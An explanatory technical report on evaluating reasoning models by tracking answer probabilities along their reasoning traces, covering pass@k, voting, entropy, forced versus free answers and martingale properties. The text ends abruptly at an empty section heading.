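# Evaluating the path of a reasoning model's answer distribution: methods, metrics and pitfalls

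## From a final score to a path of answer probabilities

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Benchmarks usually grade only the answer. An evaluator can also measure the probability of each possible answer at several points in the work. The resulting series of probabilities is called an answer-distribution trajectory. Unlike a mark of "correct" or "wrong", it shows whether the correct answer was the most probable one from the start, took the lead late, or led for a while and then fell behind.

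### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different text and different answers on different runs.

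Many language models will work through a problem step by step if the user asks, but a reasoning model does so by default because of its training. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a question and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and the right format, and did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's responses grew much longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school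 students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and the final answer. A prefix is the question plus the trace up to some cutoff point. In most work on answer probabilities, the final answer is short, either a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, so that a small program called a parser can extract it and put it into a standard form. Without a standard form, "18" and "18.0" would count as two answers.

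### How benchmarks score the answer

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Since a single run is partly luck, DeepSeek sampled between 4 and 64 responses to each question and averaged the results, a score that goes by the name pass@1:

pass@1 = (1/k) Σ pᵢ

Here k is the number of responses, and pᵢ is 1 if response i is correct and 0 otherwise. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) observes that in announcements and technical reports, developers mostly express progress in reasoning as pass@1 or as the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

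Two other scores make use of several responses at once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Chen and colleagues introduced it in their paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, with an estimator that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates. Sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and for each question compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen responses are wrong. The estimate is sound only if the n responses are independent draws from the model on the same prompt.

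Majority voting, also called self-consistency, grades only the most frequent answer among several responses. Voting raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. It can still fail on questions where pass@k succeeds, when a correct answer is among the samples but loses the vote. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts these questions, which make up the gap between the two scores, to measure the room for improvement.

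Accuracy and pass@k depend only on how many responses are correct, but voting also depends on how the wrong responses divide among the wrong answers. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider 20 responses to one question, eight of them correct. Accuracy is 40%. If nine of the 20 are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@9) is 1 − 220/167,960, or 99.9%. Both figures are the same whether the 12 wrong responses all give the same wrong answer or give 12 different ones. But if the nine vote, with ties broken at random, the vote returns the correct answer 20.5% of the time in the first case and 97.8% of the time in the second.

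So it is useful to store the answers along with their marks, even when scoring only final answers. The frequency of each answer estimates its probability given the question. We can make the same estimate at any later point in a trace.

### The answer distribution and its path

The answer distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to each possible final answer, conditional on a prefix. In symbols,

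pₜ(a) = P(Y = a | Q, C₁…Cₜ)

where Q is the question, C₁…Cₜ are the first t tokens of the trace, and Y is the final answer after parsing. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, let the model finish its reasoning from the prefix before it answers. Other researchers demand an answer on the spot, which gives a different quantity, and Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, keep the two apart.

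The probabilities must add up to 1, so evaluators must decide how to count outputs that contain no readable answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues put them in a category of their own. This choice can decide a score. Suppose a model gives three responses, one correct and two unreadable. If the unreadable ones are left out of the vote, the correct answer always wins. If they count as wrong answers, it wins at most a third of the time, as Gui and colleagues calculate.

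The answer-distribution trajectory is the sequence of these distributions along one trace, (p₀, p₁, …, pₘ). Measuring after every token would take a lot of compute, so in practice each subscript refers to one of a limited set of checkpoints. At checkpoint 0, the prefix is the question alone.

In this report's running example, two models, A and B, each produce one trace for the same question, and an evaluator measures the answer distribution at six checkpoints in each trace. The candidate answers are 12, 18 and 20, and 18 is correct. All the numbers are invented.

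| Checkpoint | A: 12 | A: 18 | A: 20 | B: 12 | B: 18 | B: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .50 | .25 |
| 1 | .70 | .20 | .10 | .20 | .70 | .10 |
| 2 | .40 | .50 | .10 | .50 | .40 | .10 |
| 3 | .55 | .40 | .05 | .40 | .55 | .05 |
| 4 | .15 | .80 | .05 | .15 | .80 | .05 |
| 5 | .05 | .95 | 0 | .05 | .95 | 0 |

Trace B has the same values as trace A, except that the values for 12 and 18 are swapped at the first four checkpoints. In trace A, the wrong answer, 12, is dominant at the start, meaning it has the highest probability. The correct answer, 18, overtakes it at checkpoint 2, falls behind again at checkpoint 3, and leads from checkpoint 4 on. In trace B, the correct answer is dominant everywhere except at checkpoint 2. If both models finish by answering 18, a benchmark gives them the same score.

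If the numbers describe what happens when the models are free to finish, the row for checkpoint 0 corresponds directly to ordinary benchmark scores. Running model A many times on the bare question would then produce the correct answer, 18, in a quarter of the runs, which is its pass@1 on this question, and a majority vote over many runs would almost always return 12. Model B would score 50%, and its majority vote would return 18. A benchmark that samples many responses estimates only this first row. The later rows follow one particular trace, and in trace A the probability of the correct answer rose from .25 to .95.

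Two formulas recur in the literature on such paths. Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The sum runs over all answers, and an answer with probability 0 contributes nothing. At checkpoint 0 of trace A,

H = −(.50 ln .50 + .25 ln .25 + .25 ln .25) = 1.04

which is close to the maximum for three answers, ln 3 = 1.10. At checkpoint 5 the entropy is down to 0.20, and it would be 0 if a single answer had all the probability. (These values are in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and 1.04 nats is 1.5 bits.)

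Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Between checkpoints 0 and 1 of trace A, 12 gains .20, 18 loses .05 and 20 loses .15, so

TV = ½ (.20 + .05 + .15) = .20

The factor of one half prevents double counting, because any probability that one answer gains must come from other answers. The result is the amount of probability that moved between answers, here a fifth of the total. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

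### Origins of the idea

The practice of cutting a trace short to see what the model would answer goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and used it to test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) instead generated fresh completions from each token of a response and plotted the resulting answer probabilities as a time series. They wrote that earlier work on uncertainty had considered "only the final destination, and not the paths". Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues introduced the term "answer-distribution trajectory" in September 2026, in a study of sixteen open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on four benchmarks. A month later, *STEP* (2026) used a reduced version that tracks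 only the probability of the model's final answer.

### Which questions the path can address

A path shows which candidate answers were in contention, whether and when the most probable one changed, and when the probabilities stopped moving. Bigelow and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a benchmark of trivia questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered with the actor Mia Sara when the correct answer was Robin Tunney. A grader would record only the error. The path shows that Robin Tunney was the most probable answer until token 34 of the response, when nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, so someone looking for the source of the error can focus on the few words around that token.

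A path can also indicate how much a trace contributed. Some benchmark questions test little more than recall. Nwadike and colleagues cite a multiple-choice item that asks which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. If a model already gives the correct option a probability near 1 when it has to answer before any reasoning, the trace was not needed for that answer. The path does not show whether the model had seen the item during training or worked it out in a single step.

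Path measurements do not assume that the trace is an accurate account of how the model arrives at its answer, because they measure only how the text affects the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the advantages of its version of the method. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether path measurements will bring practical gains, for example in predicting errors or deciding how long a model should reason.

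Other questions are about the text itself, such as whether it is faithful or valid. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A path offers partial evidence about faithfulness. If one answer's probability stays near 1 from the middle of a trace to its end, the second half probably did not determine the answer. But Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning that comes after the answer is settled can still be a faithful explanation, and that reasoning that does change the answer can be unfaithful in other ways.

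A path of answer probabilities gives almost no evidence about whether the reasoning is valid. A model can move from 12 to 18 through sound algebra or through two mistakes that cancel out, and the probabilities may be identical at every checkpoint. Finding the mistakes requires reading the trace or running a mechanical check, such as redoing the arithmetic. Flawed reasoning commonly reaches a correct answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, labels individual steps as faithful or unfaithful to the document, a narrower sense of "faithful" than the one above. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. In some of them, the model had ignored the document and used memorised knowledge that happened to agree with it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in nemotron-3-super's traces on the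 2026 AIME. The panel flagged 0.99 defects per trace when the final answer was correct and 4.86 when it was wrong.

Most defects in correct traces seem to be minor. The same panel classed only 0.17 defects per correct trace as fatal, against 2.31 per wrong trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in a correct answer. In eight, the error was in a line of thought the model was only trying out, or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the conclusion. In the other two, the argument for the correct answer failed and the model was lucky. A repaired error might appear in the path as a dip in the probability of the correct answer, followed by a recovery. An error in a side claim may not change the answer probabilities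 at all.

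## What final accuracy and entropy curves leave out

Final accuracy and the entropy curve both summarise a trace without listing the probability of every answer at every checkpoint. The entropy curve plots the entropy of the answer distribution at each checkpoint, so it shows how uncertain the outcome was along the way, but not which answers were likely. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that traces can look alike by either summary and still reach their answers differently, and they support this with a short proof and measurements on sixteen models.

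### The proof

A trajectory p₀, p₁, …, pₘ determines both its endpoint and its entropy curve. The endpoint is the dominant answer at the last checkpoint, and the entropy curve is the sequence H(p₀), H(p₁), …, H(pₘ).

The reverse does not hold, and one counterexample for each summary is enough to prove it. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a and b, and write their probabilities as a pair. For the endpoint, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compare these two paths:

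(.9, .1) → (.9, .1) → (.9, .1)

(.1, .9) → (.4, .6) → (.9, .1)

Both paths end on a, but a leads throughout the first, while b leads in the second until the last checkpoint. For the entropy curve, they compare a path that stays at (.9, .1) with one that stays at (.1, .9). Both have an entropy of 0.33 at every checkpoint, because the formula adds up one term per answer and the order of the terms doesn't matter. They conclude that the trajectory contains all the information in both summaries, and more.

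The two constant paths end on different answers, so someone who had both the endpoint and the entropy curve could tell them apart. The running example closes this gap. Traces A and B have the same endpoint and the same entropy at all six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Entropy (A and B) | Dominant answer in A | Dominant answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 18 | 12 |
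| 3 | 0.85 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 18 | 18 |

The correct answer, 18, starts in the lead only in trace B. Entropy rises between checkpoints 1 and 2 in both traces, in A because the correct answer is taking the lead and in B because it is losing it.

Swapping two answers' probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, and with three or more answers, distributions of quite different shapes can also have the same entropy. An even split between two answers, (.50, .50, 0), has an entropy of about 0.7, and so does (.77, .115, .115), which has a clear favourite.

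### The test on sixteen models

The proof shows that such pairs of traces are possible, not that models produce them. To find out whether they do, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, from the Gemma, LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi families. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions or to reason. The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), SVAMP (arithmetic problems with varied wording), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra part of MATH (competition mathematics). Each model wrote one trace of up to 600 tokens per question. Every 16 tokens, the researchers sampled 16 continuations, each running from the prefix to a final answer, and tallied the answers.

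They first compared models of similar accuracy, sorting the traces by how the correct answer's rank changed, for instance whether it was the most likely answer throughout or only became so later. Models next to each other in the accuracy ranking could have markedly different mixtures of these patterns. However, the ranking pools all four benchmarks, so two models with the same overall accuracy may have succeeded on different questions, which could account for part of the difference.

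To test entropy curves, the researchers paired traces from different models on the same question. Since traces vary in length, they rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 and measured its entropy at 101 evenly spaced points. They then examined pairs whose curves had a root-mean-square difference of at most 0.20 nats. These pairs match closely, since the largest difference between any two traces on the same question was about 1.7 nats. Even so, the paired traces could differ in which answer was dominant, whether the correct answer was dominant, and the type of success or failure. The paper plots how often they differed but does not state the rates in its text.

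The first two comparisons probably inflate the disagreement, partly because they include pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong. If two such models are certain of their answers from the start, their entropy curves are both zero throughout, but grading their final answers would already tell them apart. The comparison of success and failure types is more informative because it uses only pairs with the same outcome.

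The other is sampling noise. Suppose two answers each have a probability of .5 at some prefix. Two separate sets of 16 continuations from that prefix would disagree about the dominant answer 64% of the time (counting a tie as a separate result), although their entropies would usually be close. Measuring each trace twice would show how much disagreement noise alone causes, but the researchers do not describe such a control. The test therefore makes it likely that entropy curves hide real differences between traces, but it does not show how common those differences are.

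### Next-token entropy and answer entropy

Many papers on reasoning plot next-token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token at a given position in the trace. It does not directly measure uncertainty about the answer. Next-token entropy is a by-product of generating the text, whereas answer entropy usually requires extra sampling. The two are easy to confuse because some papers use the same term for different quantities. *ETR* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason more briefly, uses "entropy trajectory" for next-token entropy at successive reasoning steps. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, uses the phrase for answer entropy, estimated from five completions per step.

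Next-token entropy and answer entropy can move independently. A model that will certainly answer 18 may be about equally likely to start its next sentence with "So" or "Therefore", so its next-token entropy is high while its answer entropy is zero. When a model is halfway through writing the word "Wednesday", its next-token entropy is close to zero, even if four answers are still possible. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that next-token entropy in real traces tends to be highest at words that connect one part of the reasoning to the next, and lowest where the model is finishing a word or phrase.

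Evidence is mixed on whether next-token entropy tracks correctness. *ERR+* (2026) reports that entropy falls more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found similar declines in correct and incorrect traces from two Qwen models on the 2024 AIME. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on what next-token entropy captures.

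Some measures of change between reasoning steps are also easy to mistake for measures of answers. Two of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which, like total variation, is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v)/q(v)]

The divergence describes a change in the answer distribution when v ranges over candidate answers, but in both of the following measures, v ranges over the tokens in a model's vocabulary.

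*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) averages the next-token distributions at all positions in a reasoning step to get one distribution per step. It then uses KL divergence and four other metrics to compare each step's distribution with those of the next step and the last step. The paper calls the last step's distribution the "final-answer distribution", but it is an average of next-token predictions and doesn't give the probabilities of the answers 12, 18 and 20. A step full of equations will have a different distribution from a step of plain prose even if the probability of each answer is the same after both.

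The measure can still help predict correctness without information about which answers the model was considering. Freja and colleagues trained classifiers on it and scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their best classifier by F1 score, another measure of accuracy, had an AUC of 0.90 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. An AUC of 0.97 on AIME problems is less reliable because the model had solved only 33 of them, and those had to be used for both training and testing. On medical questions, the simpler classifiers scored only 0.56 to 0.67.

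*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle a false statement in the prompt. To compute one of its measures, "belief update frequency", it splits a response into sentences and, after each one, feeds the text so far to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to get that model's next-token distribution. The measure is the share of sentence-to-sentence changes in this distribution with a KL divergence above 0.10 nats. It averaged 0.63 for responses that corrected the false statement and reached the right answer, and 0.18 for the rest.

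Despite its name, the measure reflects the tested model's beliefs only indirectly, because it uses a different model's probabilities for the next token, not the tested model's probabilities for the answer. Scoring every response with the same model allows a fair comparison with proprietary models, whose own probabilities may be unavailable. But a response that objects to a false premise may score high because words like "However" and "Actually" change what kind of sentence is likely to follow, whether or not the answer probabilities change. According to the paper, a high score does not establish that a model revised a belief or corrected an error.

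### Why falling answer entropy often accompanies correct answers

If answer entropy is blind to which answer is which, its frequent correlation with correctness needs an explanation. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, state a condition under which the two go together. Whenever a further piece of reasoning lowers the answer entropy, the log-probability of the correct answer, a\*, must rise on average:

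E[ ln pₖ(a\*) − ln pₖ₋₁(a\*) | H(pₖ) < H(pₖ₋₁) ] > 0

The average is over questions and the traces the model writes, so there can be individual exceptions. In Trace A, for example, the entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.80 between checkpoints 0 and 1, while the probability of 18 drops from .25 to .20.

The definition of entropy does not guarantee the condition. In the paper's counterexample, the correct answer and a wrong one each start with probability 0.5. The model then writes one of two equally likely tokens. One raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, because the model becomes more confident whether it moves toward the right answer or the wrong one. But the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer is ½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.51.

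With two possible answers and the same one always ahead, entropy falls when the leading answer becomes more probable. This is progress if that answer is correct and a setback if it is wrong. Falling entropy should therefore be a better sign of progress in models that already tend to favour correct answers.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the link to training. Learning to predict ordinary text does not specifically reward reasoning that leads to true answers. Training on worked solutions with correct answers does, and so does reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. To check this, they computed a correlation along each trace between the answer entropy and −ln p(a\*). A positive value means that the correct answer tends to gain probability as entropy falls. These are some of the averages:

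| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −.30 | −.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | .64 | .51 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Base | −.32 | −.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | .76 | .49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | .78 | .29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B | Distilled from a reasoning model | .80 | −.77 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in every pair. Fine-tuning a base model, Gemma-2-2B, on worked GSM8K solutions also moved the correlation from negative to positive. Shuffling the tokens within each prefix, which keeps its length but destroys its meaning, reduced the distilled model's correlation on GSM8K from .80 to .02. The effect therefore does not come from prefix length alone.

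The base Qwen models are an exception to the general pattern, since their correlations on GSM8K were already high without instruction tuning. The distilled model's correlation of −.77 on MATH is also striking. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to questions that are too hard for the models. The 600-token limit may also have contributed to the distilled model's result, because models of this kind tend to write long traces. If a growing share of continuations reach the limit before answering, the separate category for unreadable outputs comes to dominate the answer distribution, and the entropy and the probability of the correct answer fall together.

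These correlations are indirect evidence for the condition. Testing it directly would require estimating the average gain at every step, which the researchers thought would take too much computation.

### Whether the added detail is useful

A critic could accept the proof but object that a finer description isn't necessarily a better one. Any list of numbers is finer than a summary of it, as exam marks are finer than their average. The full text of the trace is finer still, because together with the model it determines every answer distribution along the way. If finer descriptions were always better, the best one would discard nothing.

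The objection is right about the proof, which shows only that an ideal predictor given the trajectory would do at least as well as one given only the entropy curve, because it could compute the curve and ignore the rest. Real predictors learn from limited data and noisy estimates, so extra detail can make them worse.

A full entropy curve does not always predict correctness better than its final value. Zhao classified traces by whether answer entropy fell at every step, with a small tolerance. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, traces that met this test were correct 93.2% of the time, against 81.7% for the others. On MATH-500 the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study with four models on both benchmarks and again found gaps for the same Qwen model, of 9.6 and 27.5 percentage points. But entropy at the final step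 alone had a higher AUC than Zhao's test in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the final entropy. Zhao's test gives only a yes or no, so it cannot rank the traces within each group. Cochran also graded each trace by the majority answer among the same five completions that supplied the final entropy. On the measure Zhao had used, the final entropy did better in six or seven of the eight combinations. Still, anyone who proposes a more elaborate description should have to show that it beats the simple ones.

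Entropy can fall steadily even when the model switches answers, so a steadily falling curve does not show that the model never "changes its mind", as Zhao interprets it. If the probabilities of 12 and 18 go from (.7, .3) to (.2, .8) between two checkpoints, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.50 even though the dominant answer has changed. A steady fall also doesn't mean that the trace is heading for the right answer. In Zhao's initial run of 300 problems, 69 of the 221 traces whose entropy fell steadily were wrong. To tell whether a trace switched answers, or whether the correct answer was ever ahead, we need to know the probability of each answer at each checkpoint.

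An evaluator who estimates answer entropy by sampling has to count how often each answer occurs before applying the formula, so recording the trajectory of the answer distribution takes almost no extra work. Using entropy alone saves work only with next-token entropy, which requires no sampled answers but measures uncertainty about the next token rather than the answer.

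## The answer if stopped now and the answer if allowed to finish

An evaluator can measure a reasoning model's answer distribution at a checkpoint either by letting the model finish reasoning or by ending the reasoning there and requiring an answer. These procedures measure different quantities, and their results can differ widely at the same point in the same trace.

### Two distributions at one prefix

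The continuation distribution, pₜ(a), is the distribution over final answers if the model keeps reasoning from the prefix until it answers or reaches its token limit. The numbers for traces A and B in the running example are continuation probabilities.

The forced-answer distribution is the distribution over answers if reasoning stops at the prefix. The evaluator adds some text, z, that ends the reasoning and asks for the answer:

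fₜ(a) = P(answer = a | Q, C₁…Cₜ, z)

Zhou and colleagues, for example, insert the marker that closes the model's reasoning, then the words "Final Answer" and the beginning of a box for the model to fill in. A different z could produce different answers, so the wording is part of the definition. When a is the correct answer, they call fₜ(a) the "commitment" and pₜ(a) the "verdict". (Other papers use "commitment" for the point at which an answer settles.)

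Two imaginary traces illustrate the difference. In both, the model has a 50% chance of being right if it finishes. If it had to answer now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first trace and 25% of the time in the second. Stopping now therefore raises accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lowers it by 25 in the second. The first case could arise if the model has probably found the right result but is about to start a check that it often botches. In the second, it might be halfway through a calculation, so an immediate answer would be little better than a guess.

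Even an accurate forecast of final correctness cannot distinguish these traces, and some common tools supply only that forecast. Process reward models, which score the steps of a trace, are one example. Researchers often train them on the share of continuations from each step that end correctly, which estimates pₜ. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) also estimates pₜ if it is trained to predict whether the trace ends correctly. To decide whether stopping would improve accuracy, an evaluator also needs fₜ from the same prefix. If further reasoning would take enough compute, stopping may be sensible even when finishing would be more accurate.

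### Why the continuation distribution is a martingale

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Each answer's probability under the continuation distribution is also a martingale.

Take checkpoint 3 of trace A, where the probability of 18 is .40. Suppose the next stretch of text can go only two ways. With probability 1/3, the model notices a mistake and the probability of 18 rises to .80, as it does in trace A. With probability 2/3, the model misses the mistake and the probability falls to .20. The expected next value is

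⅓ × .80 + ⅔ × .20 = .40

which is the present value. It could not have been anything else, for the following reasons:

1. Every continuation from checkpoint 3 begins with one of the possible next stretches of text.
2. The share of all continuations that end in 18 is therefore a weighted average of the shares that follow each stretch. The weights are the probabilities of the stretches.
3. The share that follows a given stretch is the value of p(18) at the next checkpoint, if the trace takes that route.
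4. So the present value is the average of the possible next values.

In symbols, with s standing for the next stretch of text,

pₜ(a) = Σ P(s | prefix) · P(final answer = a | prefix, s) = E[ pₜ₊₁(a) | prefix ]

Repeating the argument extends the property to any later checkpoint. A single trace can still move a long way, as trace A does when it goes from .25 to .95. The property rules out a rise or fall that someone could predict from the text so far.

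It also fixes the average over many traces. If a model answers a question correctly in 25% of runs, the average chance of finishing correctly will be 25% at every checkpoint, as long as the average includes traces that have already finished. A flat average therefore doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect or, as Zhou and colleagues point out, that it does no harm. The chance of finishing correctly already includes the effect of the remaining text, good or bad.

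### Why forced answers can drift

The proof does not apply to forced answers because its second step fails. Forcing an answer at checkpoint 3 stops the run there, while forcing one at checkpoint 4 lets the model read more text first. The later runs are not the earlier ones sorted into groups, so the averages need not match.

Suppose a model always multiplies two large numbers correctly if it writes out the steps, but is right 5% of the time if forced to answer immediately. As it works through the steps, the forced-answer probability of the correct product predictably rises from .05 to 1, while the chance of finishing correctly is 1 throughout.

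This is easier to see if the model produces its forced answer greedily, always choosing the most likely token. Each prefix then has only one possible forced answer, so fₜ(a) is always 0 or 1. A value of 1 can only stay the same or fall, so if it has any chance of falling at the next checkpoint, the expected change is negative. A sequence of zeros and ones is therefore a martingale only if it never changes.

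Zhou and colleagues use "drift" for the expected change in the forced answer's chance of being correct from one step to the next. They prove that the gap between the two distributions equals the total drift still to come. They state the result for the correct answer, but the argument works for any answer a:

pₜ(a) − fₜ(a) = E[ (fₜ₊₁(a) − fₜ(a)) + (fₜ₊₂(a) − fₜ₊₁(a)) + … | prefix ]

The sum runs to the end of the trace, and its intermediate terms cancel, leaving the last forced-answer probability minus the present one, fₜ(a). At the end of the trace, the model has already answered, so the forced answer is the final answer, and the last probability is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Its expected value, given the present prefix, is the probability that the final answer will be a, which is pₜ(a). Subtracting fₜ(a) gives the left-hand side.

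For the two imaginary traces, the gaps are .50 − .75 = −.25 and .50 − .25 = +.25. On average, further reasoning will lower the score of the first trace's forced answer by 25 points and raise the second's by 25. The gap measures only the net change. If the next paragraph will probably confuse the model and the one after will probably correct it, the gap can be zero even though stopping between the two would be a mistake.

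The cancellation requires the two distributions to be the same when the trace ends. An evaluator who parses forced answers leniently but natural endings strictly, for example, would have to add a term for the mismatch.

### Conditions for the martingale property

The most basic requirement is that the trace be a random draw under the same settings as the continuations. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues meet it by sampling the trace and every continuation with the same temperature, maximum length and rule for excluding unlikely tokens. A greedily decoded trace fails this requirement because it isn't a random draw. In the example at checkpoint 3, suppose greedy decoding always takes the more probable route, where the model misses its mistake. The probability of 18 would then fall from .40 to .20 every time. This predictable drop would come entirely from decoding the trace differently from the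 continuations used to measure it.

A prefix and its continuation also need to fit together within the original run's token limit, so a continuation from a later prefix gets fewer new tokens. Otherwise, the chance of finishing correctly could rise along the trace just because the total allowance was growing. For this reason, *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), which calls this chance the "potential", subtracts the length of the prefix from its limit of 32,000 tokens.

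How an evaluation handles unfinished continuations can matter as much. Zhou and colleagues twice sampled continuations from the same 12 prefixes, all taken from traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The first time, they gave each continuation 4,096 new tokens and counted it as wrong if it had not answered by then. 16% were correct, and 76% ran out of tokens without answering. The second time, they allowed only what remained of the original 4,096 tokens but forced an answer from any continuation that ran out, and 50% were correct. Both figures are valid, but they describe different procedures, and mixing them in one path would produce jumps unrelated to the reasoning.

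Selecting traces by their outcome also breaks the property. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves that among traces that end correctly, the chance of finishing correctly tends to rise. The example shows why. Of all traces that pass through checkpoint 3, 40% end in 18. Two-thirds of those take the route through .80, since ⅓ × .80 = .267 and .267/.40 = ⅔. Among traces that end in 18, the expected next value is therefore

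⅔ × .80 + ⅓ × .20 = .60

and not .40. Among the rest it is .27. A plot that separates correct from incorrect traces will show one curve climbing and the other sinking, even if no trace had any predictable movement at the time. Averaging only over traces that are still running is selective too, and produces survivor effects.

Finally, the theorem applies to exact probabilities given the whole prefix, and a trained probe's forecasts may drift where the exact ones would not. One reason is that the probe may lose information. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a trace is equally likely to end right or wrong, and an early clue indicates which with 80% reliability. A probe that sees the clue forecasts .80 or .20. If the clue is missing from its input at the next step, its best forecast is .50. Each forecast is the best possible from its input, but anyone who saw the first could predict which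 way it would change. When the researchers trained probes on two real models, the forecasts of final correctness changed in partly predictable ways, but the researchers could not establish whether lost information or ordinary estimation error was the cause.

### A hint that changed one distribution and not the other

Zhou and colleagues also made the two distributions differ experimentally. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. From its traces on MATH-500 problems, they picked 90 points where its forced answer was correct. At each point they inserted a remark, written as if by the model, that it had made an error and that the correct answer was W. In 60 cases, W was the wrong answer the model had given most often on that problem in other runs. In the other 30, W was the correct answer plus one.

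Immediately after the hint, only 32.2% of forced answers were correct, down from 100%, and 64.4% were W. But when the model was free to continue, it finished correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint, a difference well within sampling error. Only 5.0% of continuations ended in W.

Someone who looked only at the forced answers would conclude that the model had abandoned the correct answer at most of these points, while someone who looked only at the continuations would see almost no change. By the identity above, the 61-point gap is how much the forced answers will still recover on average, so just after the hint is a very bad time to stop.

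The martingale property did not guarantee this result, because the researchers wrote the hint rather than sampling it from the model. Inserting it could have changed the chance of finishing correctly by any amount. The chance hardly moved, which is a finding about this model, presumably because it went back over the problem and rejected the hint. The experiment covers only points where the model already had the right answer. A hint might shift both distributions at points where its answer is less certain.

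A milder version of the test helps explain the drop in forced answers. At 96 points, the researchers inserted a remark that an earlier mistake had made the answer incorrect, but proposed no other answer. Forced answers were still correct 91.7% of the time and continuations 95.8%, so doubt alone had little effect. Most of the drop seems to have come from having a specific wrong answer in the text, which suggests that a forced answer can partly repeat the answer the trace most recently endorsed.

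### Forced and free answers in forecasting

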